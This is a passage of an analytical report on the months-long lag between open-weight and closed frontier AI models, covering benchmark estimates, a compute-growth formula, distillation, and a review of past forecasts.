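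That average covers several levels of ability, so it combines the 14-month lag at GPT-4's level with much shorter lags at higher levels. It also leaves out levels that open-weight models had not yet reached, because those lags were still unknown. The 2024 figure is a different measure, of how far behind open models were that autumn, so the two numbers do not show that the lag fell from twelve months to three within a year.

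### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, and estimates of its lag differ by more than six months:

- On the Intelligence Index, V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months old. This is the widest lag in yaroslavvb's series, which covers the 23 open-weight models that each beat every open-weight model before them.
- On Cloutier and colleagues' four tests, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, which they count as a match. GPT-4o was seven and a half months old.
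- On Epoch AI's October 2025 scale, V3 scored 132.3. The first closed models to score higher were o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier.

The difficulty of the tests explains much of this. yaroslavvb's series uses a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, which relies on hard recent tests, including long command-line tasks. Models from 2024 do badly on these, and a small difference between two low scores can move the matching date by months. Cloutier and colleagues' four tests were too easy, and V3 and GPT-4o both scored near the top of the scale. The ECI includes tests of varied difficulty, so its estimate is probably the fairest guide to V3's general ability.

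V3 answered without reasoning at length first, but by then the leading closed models did reason at length. OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reported a few weeks later that R1 came within 2 points of OpenAI's newest model, o3-mini, on MATH Level 5.

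R1 is the 130-day entry in Raschka's list, but on Cloutier and colleagues' tests it was still 12.1 points behind when it was released. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but also finds that it did not catch up. Even so, the 12.1-point gap was about a third of the 35.8 points that separated Llama 2 from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The lag grew again in 2025

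Open-weight models had fallen further behind on the ECI by the end of 2025, so the lag has not shrunk steadily. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 146.5, less than a point above a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July. Closed models' scores had meanwhile risen from 147.3 (OpenAI's o3, in April) to 150 (GPT-5, in August) and 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro, in November).

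Because these scores all come from one version of one index, they allow a fair comparison over time. Counting back from each open-weight release to a closed model with at least the same best estimate gives the following minimum lags:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Closed model already at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | At least 3.3 months |
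| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | At least 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | At least 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | At least 5.0 months |

The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the individual lags are rough, but they fit what Lambert, a close observer of open models, thought at the time. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he put the lag at about six months and said it was holding steady. He noted that every four to six months a new model prompts claims that open models have never been closer to the frontier, and he finds these claims overblown. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was also shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

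By then the lead among open-weight models had also passed from the US to China. Lambert observes that the open models people discussed had almost always been Meta's Llama models, but over the twelve months to February 2026 they were all Chinese.

### The releases of 2026

Some of the shortest lags on record come from 2026, although stricter tests again give longer ones. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag fell to 2.2 months in April with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI placed the same model eight months behind the frontier.

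Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June and described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, both less than ten weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. yaroslavvb put the lag at 3.4 months.

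The disagreement over coding comes largely from PortBench, CAISI's private software test. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro had scored 44%, so open-weight models had made no measurable gain on this test in two months. But on three mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about as high as the best closed models.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. This drop may exaggerate the improvement because the tests had changed. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which was not included in the results for GLM-5.2.

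Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

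Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 were mixed. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmarks among them. Kimi K3 had caught up with the frontier in some kinds of coding, but not in general. Raschka's figure of a 95-day lag implies that it matched a closed model from late April. Counting back from 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights, gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

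Moonshot shortened the lag to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December at 175 days. The main estimates since 2024 are:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Raschka, Progress Index | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | – | No lag (Epoch AI, ECI) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | – | 9.8 months | 3.5 months (from ECI scores) |
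| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | – | Caught up only after an update in May (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | – | 2.2 months | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 3.4 months | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | – | 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01, ECI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | – | – |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | – | – |

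Ergo was the best American open-weight model at its release but not the best worldwide, so its lag does not mean that the open-weight frontier fell back. The other four models in Raschka's list lagged by an average of 90 days. Their lags have shortened with each release since R1, from 130 days to 95 and then 64, but the latest is only slightly shorter than the 71 days of July 2024, so they do not clearly show convergence. The list also has no releases between January 2025 and July 2026, when open-weight models fell back on the ECI.

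### Three eras or steady convergence?

Cloutier and colleagues think that a single trend line is the wrong way to describe this history. They divide it into three eras, each beginning when a closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful:

1. **Early scaling (2022 to 2024).** Developers improved chat models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Llama 3.1 405B, with a score of 86, was the model that closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7.
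2. **Reasoning (2024 to 2025).** OpenAI began this era with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek closed the initial gap 8.5 months later.
3. **Agents (2025 onwards).** Models began to carry out long tasks with tools. Cloutier and colleagues date the start to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass it.

Within each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues also argue that the time to catch up has roughly halved with each era.

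The record since 2024 fits a cycle of falling behind and catching up better than it fits steady convergence. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), open-weight models were level with the frontier in the summer of 2024, fell behind when reasoning models appeared, recovered in early 2025, and were at least seven months behind by December 2025.

The boundaries between eras are less certain. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because it was reliable in use, though they acknowledge that GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, slightly below GPT-5, so the start of the era isn't visible on that index. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time is six months.

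The halving claim depends on a few such choices. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to 30 November 2022, which makes the first era's catch-up time almost 20 months. The catch-up times for the three eras are then about 20, 8.5 and either 4.8 or 6 months. But if R1 had already matched o1-preview in January 2025, as it does on the Progress Index, the second era's catch-up took 4.3 months, slightly less than the third's.

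Passing the model that opened an era also means less than it used to, because closed developers now replace their models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored six points higher than Kimi K2.6 on the ECI.

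scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, even without counting Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. On these figures, the Chinese developers are roughly keeping pace. But on the Intelligence Index, which gives much more weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 finds that the Chinese developers have improved faster than the American ones since the autumn of 2025.

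### The trend differs by task

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much the result depends on these weights. On the Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures published by Artificial Analysis, the average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

The lag on the coding measure fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others grew moderately. An average of all 18 measures can easily obscure the fall in coding. If the coding lag shrank by about 13.5 months and the overall average did not change, the lag on the other 17 measures must have grown by an average of about 0.8 months. An index that weights coding heavily will show the lag shrinking.

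Lambert expected coding to be the one area where open models would stay close, because developers have large amounts of public code to train on and can automatically check whether the answers work. But the gap depends on the coding task. An open-weight model led Arena's test of web pages in July 2026, a few weeks after GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench.

Outside coding and mathematics, the lag can be long even when open-weight and frontier models are both improving fast. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's IKEA furniture benchmark, where the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the score rose steadily, that lag meant a gap of about 36 percentage points.

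## Why are open-weight models months behind and not years?

The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models have much less computing power than their closed rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two of these companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More computing has led to better models for a decade, so one might expect open-weight models to be years behind rather than months. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls it surprising that closed models have not at least been pulling away.

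### How much delay should a tenfold difference cause?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute, it has doubled its effective compute.

Suppose that a leader has *r* times as much effective compute as a follower, that both multiply theirs by *g* every year, and that neither learns anything from the other. The follower is now where the leader was *L* years ago, when the leader had 1/*g*^*L* of its present effective compute. That fraction must equal 1/*r*, so *g*^*L* = *r* and

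*L* = log *r* / log *g*

If compute grows tenfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be one year behind, and one with a hundredth would be only two years behind. Lambert has wondered whether this explains the small gap, since performance seems to rise with the logarithm of compute.

The growth rate is hard to pin down. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of about three- or fourfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives these lags in months:

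| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Leader has 20 times as much | Leader has 10 times as much | Leader has 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 15.6 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 13.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 9.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Effective compute grows so fast that a tenfold disadvantage in compute puts a developer only five to twelve months behind. This alone explains why open-weight models do not trail by several years.

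The upper half of that range is more realistic for a follower that worked alone. Training compute has not always grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. A follower with little compute can also run fewer experiments, so its methods would probably improve more slowly than the leader's.

### Real models catch up faster

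Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored nearly as high on the ECI, with 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 11.4 times as much training compute. That ratio already includes the growth in compute between the two releases, so Moonshot had to make up the whole difference through efficiency. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that should have taken 12.7 months, but it took 5.7. Kimi K2.5 was still 1.8 points short, which the frontier usually takes about six weeks to gain, and adding those weeks brings the total to only a little over seven months.

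Even if GPT-5 used only half as much compute as this speculative estimate, the expected time would be nine months, which is still longer than Moonshot needed. The discrepancy is bigger for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with about an eighth of the compute. It did so three months after Claude's release, whereas the formula gives eleven months.

Comparing a single pair of models can be misleading because developers differ in how well they use their compute. xAI's closed Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5, although Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute.

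MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses more models. For each of several levels on the Intelligence Index, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the levels. At the 60-fold rate, Moonshot would have needed seven months to make up its compute shortfall, about as long as it took.

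This rate measures catch-up, meaning progress towards an ability that some model already has. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy the leaders' methods and train on their outputs. It can also look faster than it is if followers tune their models to the tests.

### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Falling costs alone do not let followers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images in the ImageNet test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper describes two effects of such falls in cost. More developers can afford any given level of performance, which it calls the access effect, and every developer gets a better model for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. Because the largest investors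 also benefit from the performance effect, they keep reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

In the formula, a saving that both sides get at the same time leaves *r* unchanged. If savings come faster year after year, *g* rises and the lag in months shrinks, but the capability gap does not close, because the leader is also improving faster.

Extra spending eventually stops helping on tasks with a maximum score. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending has barely improved them since. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses a comparison between models whose training budgets grow exponentially and models whose budgets stay constant. On measures with a maximum, such as percentage scores, the two groups converge in the long run because both end up near the top. This probably contributes to the small gaps between open-weight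 and frontier models on mathematics competitions, though the models may still differ on harder mathematics.

Pilz and colleagues also list advantages that only leaders have. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, some design their own chips, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then, efficiency improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies.

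### Copying methods

Even when a developer keeps its method secret, competitors learn that the result is possible. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several other developers produced reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where the original scored 90%. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible.

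Open-weight developers also learn from one another. Lambert observes that Chinese companies deliberately share ideas and build on each other's work, whereas in Silicon Valley friends share technical secrets after hours.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Closed developers can also read open developers' papers, and they hire researchers away from poorer competitors. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot get most of what they need by copying.

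*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model of how borrowing affects the lag. The follower advances through its own research and also absorbs a fixed share of the leader's advantage each month, about 11% in Gan's example. The follower therefore speeds up when the gap widens, because there is more to absorb, and slows down as it catches up. In the example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so if the leader stopped, catching up would take twelve months instead of six.

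The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions about the lag and the time needed to catch up, and nobody has measured it. But the mechanism could explain why the lag has gone up and down since 2024 without growing indefinitely.

### How much does distillation contribute?

After training a model on a large collection of text, a developer fine-tunes it on good solutions to problems. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that another model's outputs help mainly with fine-tuning, especially when a developer moves into a subject where its own model is weak.

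The three leading American companies have all accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Anthropic has given the most detail, as the policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, breaks these down into over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Lambert estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model, came to about 20 billion.

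That is enough to improve a model noticeably, but the volume is a poor guide to which labs catch up. DeepSeek made under 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and Anthropic did not name Z.ai, yet both have since published models that led the open-weight field. Some distillation may have gone undetected.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). CyberScoop pointed out that he did not explain how the government knew. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and said distillation was widespread in both countries, in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* translates. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence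 Kimi K3, which was released only weeks afterward.

According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weaknesses are indirect evidence of distillation. The model did well on general tests but scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, against 76% for the leading American models with their safeguards off. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so a developer that trained on Claude's outputs would have few examples of it. But Moonshot, K3's developer, may have just put less effort into hacking. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a serious threat but acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese models' strengths in science and coding come from distillation or from their developers' own priorities.

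Experiments show that distillation works better on some tasks than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three closed models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model then scored 52% to 55%, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH test, it scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11%.

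Results also depend on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights that scored 94% on MATH, close to R1's 97%, and 62% on GPQA's science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion weights still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, not far above chance.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute disadvantage "several times" without removing it. If distillation cut the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the formula would give a lag about four months shorter at 50-fold yearly growth and about six months shorter at tenfold growth. That would be a large effect, but this estimate assumes that a developer without access to closed models would do nothing to replace distillation.

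Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that developers have alternatives to distillation. American companies pay human experts large sums to write worked solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Beren, whose own company Zyphra also distils, adds that DeepSeek successfully trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no borrowed solutions to start from, although the process was less efficient.

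Lambert also thinks distillation is not decisive and is becoming less important. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and according to Interconnects, it mostly requires the model to generate its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. Lambert adds that the strongest model is not always the best teacher, and that researchers often get better results from a smaller one.

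CNAS considers distillation more important. It describes how MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless it helped. It also cites Chinese researchers who say their industry relies on distillation. CNAS thinks closed models can also help with reinforcement learning by grading attempts at tasks where a program can't easily check the answer. But it acknowledges that nobody can now measure the gain directly. A proper test would require training the same large model twice, with and without distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

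Companies go to this trouble because they find distillation worth the effort, but it may help them save money as much as it helps them build more capable models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of its chip controls. That estimate doesn't separate the effect of stopping distillation from the effect of enforcing chip controls, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

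Lambert's view seems better supported for the long run. If closed developers cut off access, some open-weight developers would probably lose months while they built other sources of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies, since large technology firms have plenty of their own data. Developers can also train open-weight models on the outputs of other open-weight models. The American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

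### When the lag only looks short

Some of the catching up reflects higher test scores more than better models, which would help explain why *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private benchmarks. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese developers need good scores to keep looking close to the frontier, which helps them raise money and attract users. Developers who are behind can also use popular tests to see exactly what to improve, and many of these tests have answers that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning.

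Closed developers can shorten the published lag by holding models back. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models and were delaying them because of legal uncertainty. Such a delay would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. scaling01 also says luck may have played a part, since analysts tend to pick out the fastest-improving Chinese developers, whose risky bets happened to succeed.

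### What could make the lag longer

Most of the compute that AI developers buy goes into experiments. A developer with ten times as much compute can try more ideas and check whether they still work in larger models. Some of the most valuable ideas save more compute the larger the model is, so they benefit rich developers most. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, though DeepSeek and others have also found important efficiencies. The leaders' advantage would grow if their models began to speed up research substantially.

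If the compute ratio doubles, the formula adds two to four months to the lag. Epoch AI thinks the ratio may grow over the next few years, as American companies build data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each while export controls limit Chinese chip purchases.

Closed developers also get data from paying users. When people use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex at work, the company can learn what problems they have and whether the answers were useful. In Interconnects, Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate, because reinforcement learning can use such feedback directly. A company that publishes weights sees little of what people do with them on their own machines.

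A developer that publishes its models also earns less from them. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to a published model, so the developer competes with other hosts for users of its own model. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, and notes that investors have begun to worry about how these developers will make money. Lambert, who is far more sympathetic to open models, also expects funding to matter more than technical skill.

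### Who chooses to publish

The lag also depends on whether companies with strong models release the weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models, saying that they protect privacy, that outside scrutiny makes them safer and that other developers would help improve Meta's models. Chinese start-ups can become known by releasing weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek's success with R1 when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

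A company whose model is good enough to sell has a reason to keep it closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level closed models had first reached two months earlier. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, was at least five months behind. If Meta had published the weights immediately, the lag at release would have been about three months shorter, though the margins of error on these scores are wide. Meta said at the time that it would eventually offer open versions, and Muse Spark Open was available to download by December.

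Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. A withheld model widens the lag only if it would have been the best one available to download. Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba kept closed in September 2025, scored 144.9 on the ECI, slightly below a smaller Qwen model that was already available to download. Withholding its successor, Qwen4-Max, may have widened the lag. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched the model without releasing the weights, and that the company claimed its performance rivalled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

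## What has been forecast, and how accurate were the forecasts?

Few forecasts of the open-weight lag are precise enough to check. Forecasters have extrapolated from past measurements, reasoned from causes such as computing power and secrecy, or relied on judgement, as in expert surveys and prediction markets. The forecast that the lag will stay near its past average has been the most accurate so far, though there have been very few chances to test it.

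### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In the post tracing the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, Dborin also forecast in June 2026 that the lag would reach zero around 3 December, about six months later. Dborin got this date by fitting a straight line to the lag and extending it.

Dborin's post contained two forecasts for December, one of no lag and one of a lag of about five months. Dborin warned readers against believing the first, because the average lag across 18 measures was flat at just under five months.

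On 3 December Raschka measured a standing lag of 93 days. He used the Progress Index rather than the index that Dborin extended, so the test is inexact. Even so, open-weight models had clearly not caught up, and the flat line was closer to the measured lag than the falling one. Amazon released Ergo, a major open-weight model, almost on schedule on 1 December, but it was 175 days behind.

A trend line for the lag depends heavily on which releases it starts and ends with. In yaroslavvb's series for the Intelligence Index, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the line ends instead with GLM-5.2, the next release, which was 3.4 months behind in June, it reaches zero in late March 2027, more than six months later. V3's lag was also the widest in the series, so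 any line that starts there must slope downwards.

A straight-line forecast also doesn't stop when the gap reaches zero. If Dborin's line had been right that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December, extending it would have put them ahead the next day and further ahead every month after that. In Gan's model of copying, by contrast, followers slow down as they approach the leader.

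### Assuming that nothing changes

The obvious alternative is to expect the next lag to equal the average of the earlier ones. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 were 71, 130 and 95 days behind at release, an average of 99. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind, so this forecast would have been 35 days too long. (The average is even closer to the 93 days of 3 December, but that is a coincidence, because 93 days is a standing lag and the other figures are lags at release.)

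One release is a weak test. The table below applies three simple rules to each release, using only the releases before it:

| Release | Actual lag | Average of earlier lags | Same as the previous lag | Previous change repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | 71 | 71 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 101 | 130 | 189 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 99 | 95 | 60 |

Across the two Kimi models, forecasts based on the average of earlier lags were off by a mean of about 20 days, compared with 33 days for reusing the previous lag and 49 for repeating the previous change in the lag. That last method was almost exactly right for Kimi K3.1 Pro but more than three months off for Kimi K3. With so few releases, one more could change this ranking. The forecasts were reconstructed afterward, since Raschka published his figures only in December 2026.

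The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows another rough check. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. It later found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, so a forecast that the lag would stay at three months would have been off by only one month.

Assuming that the gap will stay the same works badly at turning points. In June 2024, the best evidence on the ECI was that DeepSeek-V2 had taken about 14 months to match GPT-4. A forecaster who expected the gap to stay at that length would have been wrong by more than a year by the end of July, when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models. Assuming no change would also have missed that open-weight models would fall behind again that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

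### Opposite predictions in the summer of 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called human-level AI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He expected open models to matter much less soon. He argued that the leading companies were already making nearly all the progress in algorithms and had stopped publishing it. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* quotes his prediction of "far more divergence ahead", including between closed and open models.

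A month later, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, Mark Zuckerberg predicted nearly the opposite. He wrote that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting the next year, but they did not. Cloutier and colleagues recall that Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, soon ended the excitement about open models that R1 had created. Meta then kept its next leading model, Muse Spark, closed at launch.

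Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the stronger claim that open-source AI would be unbeatable by the end of 2025. Under the rules of a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, he would be right if either open models filled the leaderboards, with the successors to GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or most business spending on running AI went to models built on open ones. An unclear outcome would count against him. The leaderboard condition clearly failed, since the best open-weight model in December 2025 was at least seven and a half months behind the frontier on the ECI.

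Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to grade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions and calls only this one wrong, on the grounds that open models were three to six months behind and much cheaper to use. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months would not change that grade. Under the scorecard's terms, the question reopens if the lag exceeds about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

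A reader of the scorecard objected that the forecast was a miss but not a clear one, because open models are still far behind and investors evidently think closed developers have a lasting advantage. The scorecard's author partly agreed that open models could remain strong while closed developers kept a durable lead. Aschenbrenner was right if his claim is read more narrowly, to mean that the very best models would stay closed.

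Whether the lag has grown or shrunk also depends on the starting date. It has shrunk since June 2024, when open-weight models had only just matched GPT-4. But it has grown to between four and six months since the end of July, when they were briefly level with the frontier. Neither comparison shows the large divergence that Aschenbrenner expected.

He was right that the leading companies had become secretive. But he did not estimate how many months secrecy should add to the gap, and other causes, such as distillation and the fast growth of effective compute, worked in the opposite direction. Arguments from causes often identify a real force without showing that it is strong enough to outweigh the others.

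### Lambert's bets

Lambert published a longer list of expectations in Interconnects in mid-2026. Some of his bets can be put in a form that people can check:

| Bet | When it falls due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight developers are the first to have trouble raising money | As soon as late 2026, with no end date | Not yet due |
| The trouble shows in how fast their models improve | 3 to 9 months after it begins | Not yet due |
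| American closed developers clearly draw ahead | No date given | Not yet due |
| The US slowly regains ground in the adoption of open models | From early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Open models take a growing share of paid use for repetitive tasks | No date given | Not yet due |
| People keep calling for bans on some open models, but bans prove unworkable | No date given | Met so far |

None of these bets has clearly failed, but only the one on adoption has even a specific starting date. If funding trouble began in December 2026, for example, its effects on the models should appear between March and September 2027. But the funding bet doesn't say when the trouble should begin, so if it never did, Lambert could still say that it was coming.

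The last bet has come true only in that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, which does not show that a ban would have been unworkable. Lambert argues that training a strong model costs little compared with running it for many users, so if the US banned open models above some amount of training compute, another country would train and publish them anyway.

Lambert's bet that closed developers will draw ahead is the most important and the hardest to settle. The lag at release on the Progress Index has fallen since he wrote, but this doesn't settle the bet, because he also expects open-weight developers to keep pace on established benchmarks. He thinks closed models cope better when one person keeps bringing them new kinds of problems, and that benchmarks capture this poorly. If he is right, an index could show a steady lag while closed models pulled ahead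 in practice. Testing the bet would require choosing a different measure in advance, such as results on private tests or the choices of customers who can easily switch models.

Lambert's evidence on adoption in mid-2026 was the success of Google's Gemma 4, along with models from Nvidia and the American start-up Arcee AI. Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open have since increased the supply of American models, but the bet is about how many people use them, and he expects China's momentum to take a long time to fade.

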